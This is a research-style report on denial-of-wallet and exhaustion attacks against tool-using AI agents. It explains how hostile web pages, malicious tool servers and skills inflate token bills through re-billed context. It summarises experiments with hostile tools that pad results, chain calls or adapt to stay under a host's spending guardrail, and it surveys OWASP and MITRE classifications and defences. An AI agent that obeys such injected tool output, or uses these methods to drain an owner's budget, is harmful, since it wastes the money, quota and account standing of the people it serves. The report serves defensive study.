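# Availability and cost exhaustion attacks against tool-using AI agents

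## Agents, their budgets and who attacks them

An exhaustion attack on an AI agent makes the agent waste its owner's limited resources, which can be money, permitted requests, or the trust of another company's platform. The attacker can do this without stealing anything or breaking into any system. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls an outside tool, reads the result and chooses again, until the task ends. Each turn uses up resources, and text from strangers (web pages, documents, tool results) affects how many turns there are and how much each one uses. When the damage is a bill for useless computation, security researchers call the attack denial of wallet, a term borrowed from cloud computing.

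### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a software library no longer installs. The host, the program that runs the agent, combines the request with its fixed instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then sends this first input to a model provider. The provider charges for the input and counts it against the account's rate limit, which caps requests or tokens per unit of time.

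The model answers with a tool call, a request to use an outside function, in this case a web search. The host passes the call to a search service, which has its own rate limit and may charge a separate fee. The service returns a list of pages, and the host adds the list to the earlier text and sends all of it to the model again.

This time the model outputs a tool call to open a discussion on a code-hosting site. The host fetches the page while logged in as the developer, so the site attributes the request to the developer. If the agent opened hundreds of pages in a minute, or posted junk in the discussion, the site might restrict the developer's account. The host then puts the page's text into a third model call, and the model writes its answer.

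Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. The agent's owner may not know which company or hobbyist runs a server. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the July 2026 version of MCP treats each request as self-contained and leaves the host to maintain the conversation history. Some hosts rebuild the history themselves, and others let the model provider store it. In both designs, old tool results can enter the model's input again and be billed again.

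An agent may also have skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that it follows for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a spreadsheet. Unlike a tool server, which supplies text when the agent calls it, a skill influences which calls the agent makes.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a weakness they call local cost blindness. The model chooses its next step based on the current state of the task, while the host keeps the running total of spending. Unless the host includes that total in the input, the model tends to favour whatever looks like progress, which can include a hostile tool result.

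### What the task costs

Providers meter text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. They count input tokens, which the model reads, separately from output tokens, which it writes, and output often has the higher price. The text the model receives on one call, including earlier tool results that the host has kept, is its context. The cost of a task is then a plain sum over its model calls:

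C = Σ (pᵢ · r_in + oᵢ · r_out)

Here pᵢ and oᵢ are the numbers of input and output tokens in call i, and r_in and r_out are the prices per input and output token. The table shows the cost of the developer's task at assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with each tool result 2,000 tokens long.

| Model call | Input | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
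| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, request | 3,000 | 200 | $0.0120 |
| 2 | All of that, the first tool call, the search results | 5,200 | 200 | $0.0186 |
| 3 | All of that, the second tool call, the opened page | 7,400 | 500 | $0.0297 |
| Total | | 15,600 | 900 | $0.0603 |

The two tool results totaled 4,000 tokens, but the provider billed 15,600 input tokens because each call to the model included the earlier text again.

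If the opened page is hostile and 50,000 tokens long, the third call costs about 17 cents and the whole task about 20 cents. An amplification factor is resource use under attack divided by a baseline, so it means very little without a stated baseline. This attack has a factor of 3.4 relative to the honest run of the same task and 17 relative to the first model call alone.

Real bills are more complicated, since providers may, for instance, price cached input separately from fresh input. Twenty cents is a small sum, but an operator whose agent met that page in 100,000 tasks a day would pay about $14,400 a day extra, and a task that an attacker stretched from three calls to three hundred would cost far more than 20 cents. Inputs are also getting longer without any attack. Zhang and colleagues cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, in which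 the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens at the end of 2023 to over 5,400 two years later.

### What an attacker can use up

An agent's budget is the money its owner is prepared to spend on model calls and paid tools. Some owners set a hard limit that stops further spending, while others have only an alert that reports it. With only an alert, the agent keeps running during an attack and the bill keeps growing. A hard limit prevents this and is usually worth having, but wasted calls can then use up the budget and stop the agent before it finishes its work, so the attack causes an outage instead.

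An agent can reach its rate limit or use up its quota even when its user has plenty of money. A quota is a fixed allowance for a longer period, such as a week or a month, and many people pay for their agents through flat subscriptions that include one. An attack that uses up this quota doesn't raise the subscriber's bill, but it leaves them without an agent until the quota resets. In practice, loss of service and extra cost often occur together. FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, a threat entry from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, groups exhausted token budgets, throttling (a provider slowing or refusing requests) and unplanned cost together.

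Standing is the permission and trust that an account has with a platform. Unlike a budget, it has no reset date. The platform decides whether to restrict or restore an account, and the owner may have to appeal. One burst of pointless searches can run up fees, use up the search service's rate limit, and damage the account's standing by looking like abuse by its owner.

### Neighbouring problems

Unlike data theft, an exhaustion attack doesn't require private data or a way to get it out. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker controls only the text that a remote tool returns, and has no credentials, no access to files or the internal network, and no influence over the model or its provider. The victim's task can be as harmless as looking up the weather. Many protections for agents check for leaks or for tasks that have veered off course, so they can miss this kind of attack.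 The tool result can have the right format, stay on topic and break no content rule, and the agent may still do exactly what its user asked, but at far greater length.

Stolen API keys also produce large bills, but the thief wants the computation. An API key identifies a paying account to the provider, so someone who steals one can run models at the owner's expense. *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes attacks meant to cause financial harm from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's resources for their own purposes. An owner can stop a thief by cancelling the stolen key and issuing another. In an exhaustion attack, the owner's own agent sends the requests with the owner's own key, so cancelling the key takes the agent out of service, as the attacker intended.

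Some cases fall in between. In LeechHijack, a study cited by Zhang and colleagues, an MCP tool inserts unauthorised work into the results of legitimate calls, so the victim's agent does someone else's computing without anyone having stolen a key.

Accidental overspending is harder to distinguish from an attack, since a badly built loop and a sabotaged one can run up identical bills. The FINOS entry lists poorly throttled loops alongside expensive prompts and does not try to separate accidents from attacks. The cause hardly matters for a spending limit, but it matters for detection because attacks, unlike accidents, can adapt. One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks treats continued tool use as a sign that it has stayed under the host's guardrail, and lets its results grow only while it keeps a margin below that point. A monitor tuned on past accidents may well miss this attack.

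### Who attacks, and who pays

The weakest attackers control only their own user requests. Anyone who can type into a company's public assistant can give it a long, pointless task, and the company pays because the assistant runs on the company's account. But the company can see which user sent the request and block that user.

An attacker can reach an agent indirectly, through a web page or document that the agent reads on someone else's behalf. The person or organization the agent is working for usually pays, and may never learn which page was responsible. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections (instructions hidden in content to steer an AI that reads it) in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers matched known phrases, had the Gemini model judge the intent behind each match, and reviewed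 the results by hand. They found a page that tried to lure AI readers to a second page, which streams text without end. Google suggests that the page's author might have hoped to waste the reader's resources or cause a timeout.

One such page shows that somebody has tried the idea, but not how often it works. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure does not measure growth in exhaustion attacks, because Google classified the endless page as deterrence and used "malicious" only for theft and destruction. The survey probably undercounts deterrent pages, because Common Crawl skips sites that ask crawlers to stay away, and the owners of those sites are the most likely to set traps for crawlers that ignore the request.

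An attacker who controls a tool server can do more, because they see each call the agent makes to it and can answer differently every time. They may have run the server from the start or taken over a legitimate one. Whoever owns the key the host uses pays the bill. If the owner is a subscriber on a flat plan, they lose quota and the model provider pays for the extra computing.

An installed skill is closest to the agent's decisions, and the person who installed it pays for what it does. In Clawdrain, a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, a malicious skill multiplied token use six to seven times in a realistic deployment of the open-source agent OpenClaw, connected to a real, paid model service. Attacks are not limited to these four positions. *From Shield to Target*, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, traced hostile content through messages between agents and through memory that several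 agents share.

The page that Google found fits a motive of protest, or at least a site owner's wish to keep AI readers out. Someone with a grudge and an easy method could also sabotage an agent without profiting from it. A competitor could raise a rival's costs or take its assistant offline on a busy day, and an extortionist could demand payment to stop an attack. The competitor's and extortionist's motives deserve less weight than protest because they are inferred from who would benefit, and this report cites no documented attack on an agent to support them.

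### How the standard lists classify it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the last entry in the 2025 edition, covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. It names denial of wallet as an example. The category extends beyond exhaustion to include copying a model by sending it many queries. It is still too narrow for agents, because in its example scenarios the attacker sends requests directly to the application and the service provider bears the cost. Those scenarios fit an abusive user of a public assistant, but they omit attacks through a web page that an agent reads on someone else's behalf.

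For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents and updated the rankings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, which OWASP attributed to the resources and costs involved in tackling it. Invicti, a security software company, reports the same move and links it to a new emphasis on cost asymmetry. It quotes a sentence from the new entry, according to which attackers can cause "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The same sentence lists stolen credentials as one of the means, so OWASP's category covers credential theft as well as sabotage.

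The sixth-place ranking does not measure how common these attacks are. Prompt injection ranks first on the 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts.

MITRE divides the subject by the attacker's aim. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests that degrade a service or shut it down, and inputs that force heavy, useless computation. Cost harvesting is the entry for attacks on the bill, though MITRE adds that the same pressure can slow a service or make it unavailable. It has three sub-techniques:

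- MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes large numbers of ordinary requests, which an attacker can automate.
- MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* describes a smaller number of costly ones, which may be harder to detect.
- MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes prompt injections or poisoned tool data that push an agent into needless searches and tool calls, or into handing tasks to itself over and over.

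The agentic entry fits hostile pages and tool servers best, because the attacker never has to send a request to the victim's service. Neither scheme yet covers standing, such as the account that an agent's owner can lose on someone else's platform. OWASP's 2025 entry and MITRE's two main techniques deal with money, computing resources and the availability of the victim's own service.

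## Denial of wallet in cloud computing

Attackers were running up cloud customers' bills long before there were AI agents to attack. A company that rents a fixed server pays the same rent however many requests reach it. If an attacker floods the server, the site slows down or crashes, and the company loses business until the flood ends.

Cloud platforms replaced the fixed server with automatic scaling. As traffic rises, the platform starts more machines, or more copies of a program, and charges for them. A site that would once have crashed under an attacker's flood of requests can now stay up, but its owner pays for answering them. Serverless computing takes this furthest. The customer uploads a function, a small program that runs when something triggers it, such as a web request or a new file, and the platform decides how many copies to run. The customer pays for each run and nothing for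 idle time. This suits a small business with little traffic, but anyone who can trigger the function can add to the bill.

### From economic denial of sustainability to denial of wallet

In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security architect at the IT company Unisys, named the problem "economic denial of sustainability". *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009), a discussion among cloud developers, quotes his warning that an attacker could "manipulate service usage billing in orders of magnitude" with traffic that looked legitimate.

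Several people in the discussion replied that this was nothing new. One recalled hackers who took revenge on companies with bad customer support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines. Another compared the attack to click fraud, in which fake clicks on an advertisement use up a rival's budget, but pointed out that Google and Yahoo had accepted responsibility for fake clicks and treated them as a cost of doing business, while Amazon left its cloud customers to protect themselves. Hoff conceded that the idea was not particularly new, but answered that most businesses lacked the means of a Yahoo or an eBay to detect such attacks. When someone quoted Hoff's phrase "death by a thousand cuts", Ramasubramanian (2010) replied that the security community already called this distributed denial of service (DDoS), a flood of traffic from many machines at once.

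Work under the next name, fraudulent resource consumption, explained more clearly why the attack is hard to stop. Idziorek and Tannian (2011), in *Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin*, described hostile requests that "differ in intent but not in content" from honest ones, so a filter that examines one request at a time cannot tell them apart. Idziorek (2012), in a dissertation titled *Exploiting cloud utility models for profit and ruin*, added that cloud contracts made customers pay for all the computing they used, whether or not the use was in good faith. The dissertation proposed three measures for separating an attack from normal web activity and a method for identifying the attacking clients. In experiments, an attacker who had not seen the site's traffic logs had difficulty imitating the regular patterns of real visitors.

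An attacker can also get someone else to generate the traffic. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2016), in *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks*, studied ten free public services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and LinkedIn, and found that attackers could use each one to run up a cloud customer's bill. The highest amplification factor was 135,000, presumably relative to the attacker's own traffic. If so, it shows how little traffic the attacker has to send, but the size of the bill can't be calculated from it alone.

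Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, gave the current term its first academic definition, the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim financially through inflated bills. Kelly's 2023 doctoral thesis, which grew out of the paper and is also titled *Denial of Wallet*, traces the phrase to a 2013 tweet about the bill for a virtual machine that somebody had left running, so the term may have started as a joke about an accident. Kelly also accepts that it can describe abuse of any pay-per-use cloud product, which is closer to how people now apply it to AI.

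### Floods, leeches and oversized inputs

To avoid testing a denial-of-wallet attack on a real account, Kelly and colleagues built a small serverless platform from four desktop computers, with one as the victim and three as attackers. A program estimated what the same usage would cost at four commercial providers. They first ran an ordinary flooding tool from a single machine for an hour, with no protection in place. It triggered more than 130,000 function runs, about 36 a second, and the platform added copies of the function to keep up. A rate limit on each source address then contained the damage that one machine could do.

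Rate limiting works against floods because an attacker must use up a server's capacity all at once to crash it. A bill, however, adds up over the whole month. Kelly and colleagues therefore proposed "leeches", programs that trigger a function indefinitely at a rate low enough to stay under the limit. Many leeches on different machines look like many customers. If a defence adjusts its limit to recent traffic, attackers can also raise that limit by increasing their request rate gradually.

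Fake traffic may also mislead the service's owner. In one scenario that Kelly and colleagues describe, a competitor sends a startup fake usage for months, the startup spends money because it appears to be growing, and then the traffic stops. By then, the startup may have lost more on that spending than on its computing bill.

An attacker can also make each run more expensive. Kelly and colleagues wrote a function that shrinks uploaded pictures to thumbnails and ran it on AWS Lambda, the serverless product of Amazon Web Services. Runs took an average of 0.24 seconds for a picture 540 pixels across and 9.9 seconds for one 8,640 pixels across, an amplification factor of 41. Both pictures are valid uploads unless the developer has set a maximum size.

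### What a month of slow requests costs

The computing charge for a serverless function is a product of four numbers:

cost = requests × seconds per run × gigabytes of memory × price per gigabyte-second

Kelly and colleagues based their main cost estimate on a function that makes thumbnails. It has half a gigabyte of memory and runs for 2.95 seconds, roughly the time it needs to process a smartphone photo. They assumed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, with 1,000 machines. *Non-Obvious Denial of Service* (2021), a blog post on the costs of such attacks, gives the Lambda price at the time as $0.0000166667 per gigabyte-second, which is one gigabyte of memory reserved for one second. If each machine sends 2,000 requests an hour, the calculation for a 30-day month is as follows.

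| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 machines × 2,000 an hour × 720 hours | 1.44 billion |
| Computing per request | 2.95 seconds × 0.5 GB | 1.475 GB-seconds |
| Total computing | 1.44 billion × 1.475 | 2.124 billion GB-seconds |
| Charge | 2.124 billion × $0.0000166667 | about $35,400 |

Kelly and colleagues report a bill of roughly $40,000 for the month and $400,000 to $500,000 for a year. Their calculator also included charges for the requests themselves. Of the four providers, Google was the most expensive and Microsoft the cheapest. The published figure only makes sense if each machine in the botnet sends 2,000 requests an hour. The paper could also be read as saying that the whole botnet sends 2,000 an hour, but the bill would then be about $35 a month.

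Two thousand requests an hour is about 33 a minute. A single web page can trigger several requests as it loads, so a per-minute limit low enough to stop the leech could also block real visitors. The leech is easier to spot over a longer period because it sends 48,000 requests a day, and a customer who uploaded photos at that rate for a month would stand out in any daily total. An attacker could get around daily totals by using more machines at lower rates, which need not cost much. Generic botnets rent from $5 a day, according to a report by the security company Trend Micro that Kelly cites.

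These are calculated costs for an attack that nobody carried out. They favour the attacker, but the yearly figure depends almost entirely on how long a real victim would take to notice, which the calculation does not establish.

### Which defences researchers have tested

In *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*, Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025) found only ten studies that met their criteria. They sort the attacks into sudden bursts, slow streams that blend into normal traffic, and chains in which one function triggers others. They consider rate limits useful against bursts, though the limits may make a shop turn away customers on its busiest day. Time limits on each run stop very long jobs but are hard to set where legitimate jobs vary in length. Cost alerts can reveal a slow stream, unless the recipients have learned to ignore them. A spending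 cap works against all three as a last resort but may stop the service. Kelly and colleagues had already noted the same risk for timeouts and throttling.

Most of the experimental work has gone into detectors, which try to recognize an attack from patterns across many requests. The review lists four that researchers built for serverless platforms:

| Detector | What it examines | Reported result |
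|---|---|---|
| Gringotts | Processor use, memory and run time of functions | Over 95.75% accuracy, with a delay of 1.86 seconds |
| DoWNet | Request traffic, drawn as a heat map | 97.98% accuracy |
| FODWNN-DoWAD | Traffic patterns over time and by frequency | 99.05% accuracy |
| FaaSMT | Records of which function called which | No accuracy figure |

DoWNet, which Kelly developed, turns a month of requests into an image with one pixel per hour, then uses an image classifier to sort the images into normal traffic and several types of attack. Its 97.98% result is less impressive than it looks, because the traffic came from a simulator by the same research group, so the figure measures how well the classifier separates simulated attacks from simulated customers. Kelly also found that simple leeches were often detectable because they kept sending requests through the quiet hours when real visitors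 were asleep, a mistake that a more careful attacker would avoid.

In *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment*, Lavi, Brodt and colleagues (2024) came closer to real conditions by running two open-source applications on AWS and monitoring them with Amazon's logs. Their model detected every attack they tried, with a false alarm rate of 0.003. But they simulated both the users and the attacks, and they were looking for functions that an intruder had already taken over, which is a different problem from detecting an outsider who sends valid requests to an uncompromised function.

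There is very little real attack data to test against. Kelly knew of no publicly disclosed case of a deliberate attack of this kind on serverless functions. The nearest example in Kelly's thesis is a Dallas police app for reporting misconduct, which people reportedly flooded with K-pop videos. Dorsett and colleagues suspect underreporting, since companies may fail to recognize an attack or prefer not to disclose their losses. They surveyed security and network professionals in Australia and found that all of them knew of DDoS, while 13.6% knew of denial of wallet and none could confirm that their organization had been a victim. The sample was probably tiny, because 13.6% and another figure in the survey, 22.7%, match three and five people out of 22. The lack of known cases could mean that attacks are rare, or that victims pay the bill and attribute the increase to their own growth.

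### The bill for an empty S3 bucket

The best-documented bill of this type was an accident. In 2024 a software engineer, Maciej Pocwierz, created a private bucket (a named container for files) in Amazon's S3 storage service, put a few test files in it, and later found a charge of about $1,300. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports that the bucket had received nearly 100 million requests to store files in one day.

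The Stack's *An attacker could run you up a huge AWS bill* quotes the bucket owner's explanation of the requests. A popular open-source tool used a placeholder name for its backup bucket, and he had happened to choose the same name for his own. Strangers who ran the tool with its default settings were unknowingly trying to save their backups in his bucket. S3 refused the requests but still charged him for them.

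The published figures don't fully explain the bill. Willison (2024), a programmer, gives the price as $5 per million storage requests, accepted or rejected, so 100 million would cost about $500. InfoQ adds that half the requests came through a different region and that S3 charged extra for redirecting them. Even if S3 had charged twice for that half, the total would be only $750. AWS cancelled the bill but told Pocwierz that this was an exception.

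Nobody had attacked him, but the case showed that someone could do it on purpose knowing only a bucket's name. Bucket names were never meant to be secret, and The Stack reports that an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog found more than 63,000 of them in a quick search of public code. Owners could change a name only by creating a new bucket and copying the files across. Setting the bucket to charge the requester didn't help, because S3 still billed the owner for requests it refused.

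Amazon changed its billing to fix a problem that customers could not fix themselves. In *Amazon S3 will no longer charge for several HTTP error codes* (2024), published on 13 May, about two weeks after the story spread, AWS announced that bucket owners would no longer pay for requests that S3 refused with an "access denied" error if they came from outside the owner's account or organization. AWS (2024) credited a customer's report for the change. In August, AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024) confirmed that the new rule applied in every region. Customers did not have to change anything, and outsiders could no longer run up an owner's bill by flooding a private bucket with rejected requests.

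A participant in *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, a 2009 thread among network operators, had suggested this kind of solution fifteen years earlier. He or she argued that economic denial of sustainability was easy to solve, because a customer only had to negotiate a contract that kept attack traffic off the bill. Few customers can negotiate with Amazon, but the participant was right to look for the solution in the billing terms. Whoever sets the billing rule can remove an attack, and a provider that has to absorb the cost of abuse has a reason to prevent it.

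This solution works only if the provider can tell which requests to leave off the bill. S3 had already identified Pocwierz's unwanted requests by refusing them. It can't identify a leech that downloads a public file this way, because that request succeeds. Under AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses*, bucket owners still pay for successful requests and for most errors that the requester causes. The listed exceptions don't include, for example, a request for a missing file in a public bucket.

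### What carries over to agents

Kelly's thesis lists machine learning services that charge per prediction among the likely next targets, and language models billed by the token are such services. The difficulty that Idziorek and Tannian identified also applies here, because hostile tool results can look legitimate. A model provider therefore has no equivalent of the "access denied" error to identify which tokens it should not bill. A search service could waive its fee for calls that it refuses, but that would reduce only the smallest part of the cost.

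The cost of one request is far less predictable for an agent than for a serverless function. A serverless function has a fixed amount of memory and a time limit, most commonly five minutes according to Kelly and colleagues. At the prices above, the thumbnail function therefore costs at most a quarter of a cent per run, whatever the upload. The first model call in the developer's search for a broken software library cost 1.2 cents, about five times as much, before the agent had read any pages. At the same assumed prices, a call with a million tokens of input would cost $3, and the agent can make as many calls as its host allows. Limits on the number of requests, which gave serverless customers at least some control over their bills, are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will spend.

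A leech also has to send every request itself, month after month, whereas an agent may need to read a hostile page only once before making further requests on its own. The closest equivalent in cloud computing is chained functions, where one trigger can set off many runs. But a developer writes that chain in advance and can count its steps, while an agent chooses its steps as it runs, partly based on text the attacker wrote.

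## Tool results that are billed again on every later call

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so in the developer's search for a broken library, the provider billed the earlier text again on each call. Storing the conversation with the provider doesn't avoid the charge. OpenAI tells developers that all earlier input tokens count as input again when a host refers to a stored conversation instead of resending it. Under Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, web search results count as input while the model keeps searching and again in later turns.

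If an agent reads a hostile page once, its operator may be billed for that page many times. Zhang and colleagues call tool results that carry over into later calls "persistent billable state".

### How the input adds up

Suppose a task starts with a prompt of P tokens, each model call leads to a tool result of T tokens, and the host keeps every result. The input to the first call is P. The input to the second is P + T, to the third P + 2T, and to call number n it is P + (n − 1)T. Adding these up over N calls gives

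total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The starting prompt contributes an amount proportional to the number of calls. The tool results contribute an amount that grows roughly with the square of that number, because every call adds a new result and also repeats all the old ones. (The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which pile up too.)

If the starting prompt is 2,000 tokens and each result is 1,000, then over 20 calls the prompt contributes 40,000 input tokens and the results 190,000, for a total of 230,000. A fairer baseline than the prompt alone is the total for a host that shows the model each result once and then discards it, which is 59,000. The table extends the example to other numbers of calls, at the $3 per million input tokens assumed earlier.

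| Calls | Input if the host keeps every result | Cost | Input if the model sees each result once | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | $0.06 | 14,000 | $0.04 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $0.69 | 59,000 | $0.18 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $2.58 | 119,000 | $0.36 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $15.45 | 299,000 | $0.90 |

Keeping tool results in the context hardly matters over five calls, but over a hundred it makes the input 17 times as large. An attacker therefore gains more from prolonging a task than from making any one result longer.

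A result also costs more the earlier it arrives. If a tool returns one 10,000-token result on the first of 20 calls, the host includes it in the 19 calls that follow, which adds 190,000 tokens, or 57 cents. The same result on call 19 would add only 10,000 tokens. All the 1,000-token results in the example also add 190,000 tokens in total, but they contain about twice as much text as the one large result.

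A tool result of 10,000 tokens is not suspiciously long. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form 125,000. A size limit high enough to allow legitimate documents would also allow the hostile result.

### What cached input costs

Providers discount repeated text, so the real bill is lower than these figures. A model calculates intermediate values for every input token, and the provider can cache those values and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Caching works well for an agent's history because each call usually repeats the previous input and adds something at the end.

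Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text, which it keeps for at least 30 minutes, and 0.1 or 0.05 times to read it back. In the 20-call example, the host would store the 10,000-token result once and read it back 18 times.

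| Price of a cached read, relative to normal input | Extra input, converted to full-price tokens | Cost at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 190,000 | $0.57 |
| 0.1 | 30,500 | $0.09 |
| 0.05 | 21,500 | $0.06 |
| 0.025 | 17,000 | $0.05 |

Caching removes 84 to 91% of the cost here, but it only postpones the quadratic growth in cost as calls accumulate. If all results are the same size and a cached read costs a tenth of the normal price, the host spends more on storing new results than on rereading old ones until about the 27th call. After that, rereading costs more. At the lowest read price, this change happens at about 102 calls.

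Rereading is the largest cost in some agent work even when there is no attack. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They analysed Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending in more detail and found that cached reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work. An output token from that model costs 50 times as much as a cached input token, but the agent reread so much text that the cached tokens cost more in total.

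Savings from caching vary widely between providers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, caching reduced the cost by 50.2% at Mistral, where 58% of the input came from the cache, and by 0.9% at Groq, where only 2% did. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured savings of 41 to 80% for research agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But their agents started with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching the whole history. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how much caching would save when an attacker has filled the history with tool results.

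The discount also depends on the earlier text staying exactly the same. If anything near the start changes, the provider has to process everything after it again. Tool descriptions usually sit near the start, so a tool server that changes its descriptions during a task can make the host lose most of its discount. A slow tool can have a similar effect, because the cached text may expire before the next call.

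Some models have a higher price per token for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for high-volume work, costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic counts cached text toward that limit. If a host sends 95,000 uncached tokens, the input costs just under one cent. Adding a 10,000-token tool result would take the prompt over the limit and raise the cost to 5.25 cents, an amplification factor of 5.5. Most current Claude models cost the same per token at any length, so this affects only some agents.

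Caching does not help an agent that is constrained by rate limits rather than cost. OpenAI counts cached tokens in full toward its tokens-per-minute limits, so the 10,000-token result uses as much of the limit on the twentieth call as on the second.

### Attacks built on kept results

Zhang and colleagues tested how far a hostile tool could exploit this repeated billing. They gave an agent a tool they controlled, started each session with a very short request, and recorded the tokens the provider reported for every call. The main experiment had 243 runs, each starting with an empty history, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B.

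The researchers tried six ways of making the tool's results expensive. They calculated dollar costs for the sessions where they had a list price for the model, including some sessions from outside the 243 runs.

| What the hostile tool did | Sessions above $0.10 | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned padded results that invited another call | 14 of 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Varied the format and length of its results | 12 of 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
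| Sent the agent from one tool to another | 2 of 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
| Began with small results and enlarged them later | 17 of 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Asked the model for long answers | 1 of 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Adjusted its results to whether the agent continued | 5 of 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| Honest sessions, for comparison | 0 of 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

Of the 69 priced attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, a spending limit that the researchers also tested. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive honest session. The crudest attacks were the most expensive. An attacker who tries to stay below a host's guardrail has to return less text, so the adaptive attack had a low median.

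These dollar amounts are estimates from list prices, with all input charged at the full rate. Caching would have lowered some of them by an unknown amount, since the researchers' records don't include the cache settings. However, the live experiments had limits on turns and spending, so such an attack could cost more than $3.40.

The paper reports an amplification factor of 14,293 for a run on Mistral-Large. The factor is the session's total input tokens divided by those of the first call, and it was large because the sessions started from a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. In the 20-call example, a 2,000-token starting prompt gives 230,000 total input tokens and a factor of 115. With a 100-token starting prompt, the factor rises about 17-fold to 1,920, even though total input falls to 192,000 tokens and the victim pays less.

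Honest sessions also have high factors, since they repeat their history too. For five of the six model families, the median honest session had a factor between 24 and 55. It is therefore more useful to compare attacks with honest sessions within each family. On Mistral-Large, the median for the simplest attack was 4,337, against 24 for honest sessions. On GPT-4o-mini it was 107, against 35. On Llama-3.3-70B it was 39.8, slightly below the 42.3 for honest sessions.

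All nine of those Llama runs ended within two turns, before much history had built up, which explains their result. When the tool started with small results, the median on the same model rose to 113. Across all the models, the factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of turns, as the formula would predict. When the researchers recalculated 44 attacks as if each had stopped after two, three or four turns, the gap between the more and less vulnerable groups of models shrank from about 4 times to 1.5 times. This suggests that much of the difference came from how many turns each model ran.

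An operator can't count on a model to stop early every time, though. In eleven runs of the attack that varies its format, Llama's median factor was 1, meaning the session typically ended after a single call, but in one run the factor was 2,437.

Short attacks can be almost impossible to tell from honest work by their cost. In a separate comparison of 40 sessions, the attacks and the honest tasks all made four tool calls over four turns, and the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest tasks. Honest costs vary more than that even on a single problem. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that token use could differ by up to 30 times. A host that looks for unusual bills would probably miss a hostile tool in the first few calls, when stopping it would save the most money.

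It is unclear how well the measurements apply to agents in use today. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and none of the six model families is among the leading ones now. Newer models might recognize a pointless task sooner, or they might pursue it longer because they are better at long tasks. Zhang and colleagues built the hostile tools themselves and have not released their code or data, so others can't yet repeat the runs. They show that the mechanism works on real, paid model services, but they report no case of a real attacker using it and don't establish how often it will occur.

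### Keeping, deleting or compressing history

The obvious way to avoid being billed again for old tool results is to delete them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks at two providers, Mistral and Groq. In some sessions, the host kept every tool result in full. In others, it kept only the latest one and replaced each older result with a short note of where it had come from. In the rest, it compressed the older results into lists of facts by a fixed procedure, without calling a model.

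Each task came in two versions. In one, every new result repeated the facts gathered so far, along with some filler, so the agent didn't need the older results. At Mistral, keeping the older results cost 35.9% more than deleting them and 30.0% more than compressing them. At Groq, it cost 22.3% and 21.2% more. These figures already include the discount for cached input.

In the other version, each result contained a fact that the agent needed later and would not see again. With deletion, the agents completed only 2 of the 12 tasks at each provider. With compression, they completed 10 at Mistral and 11 at Groq, about as many as when the host kept everything.

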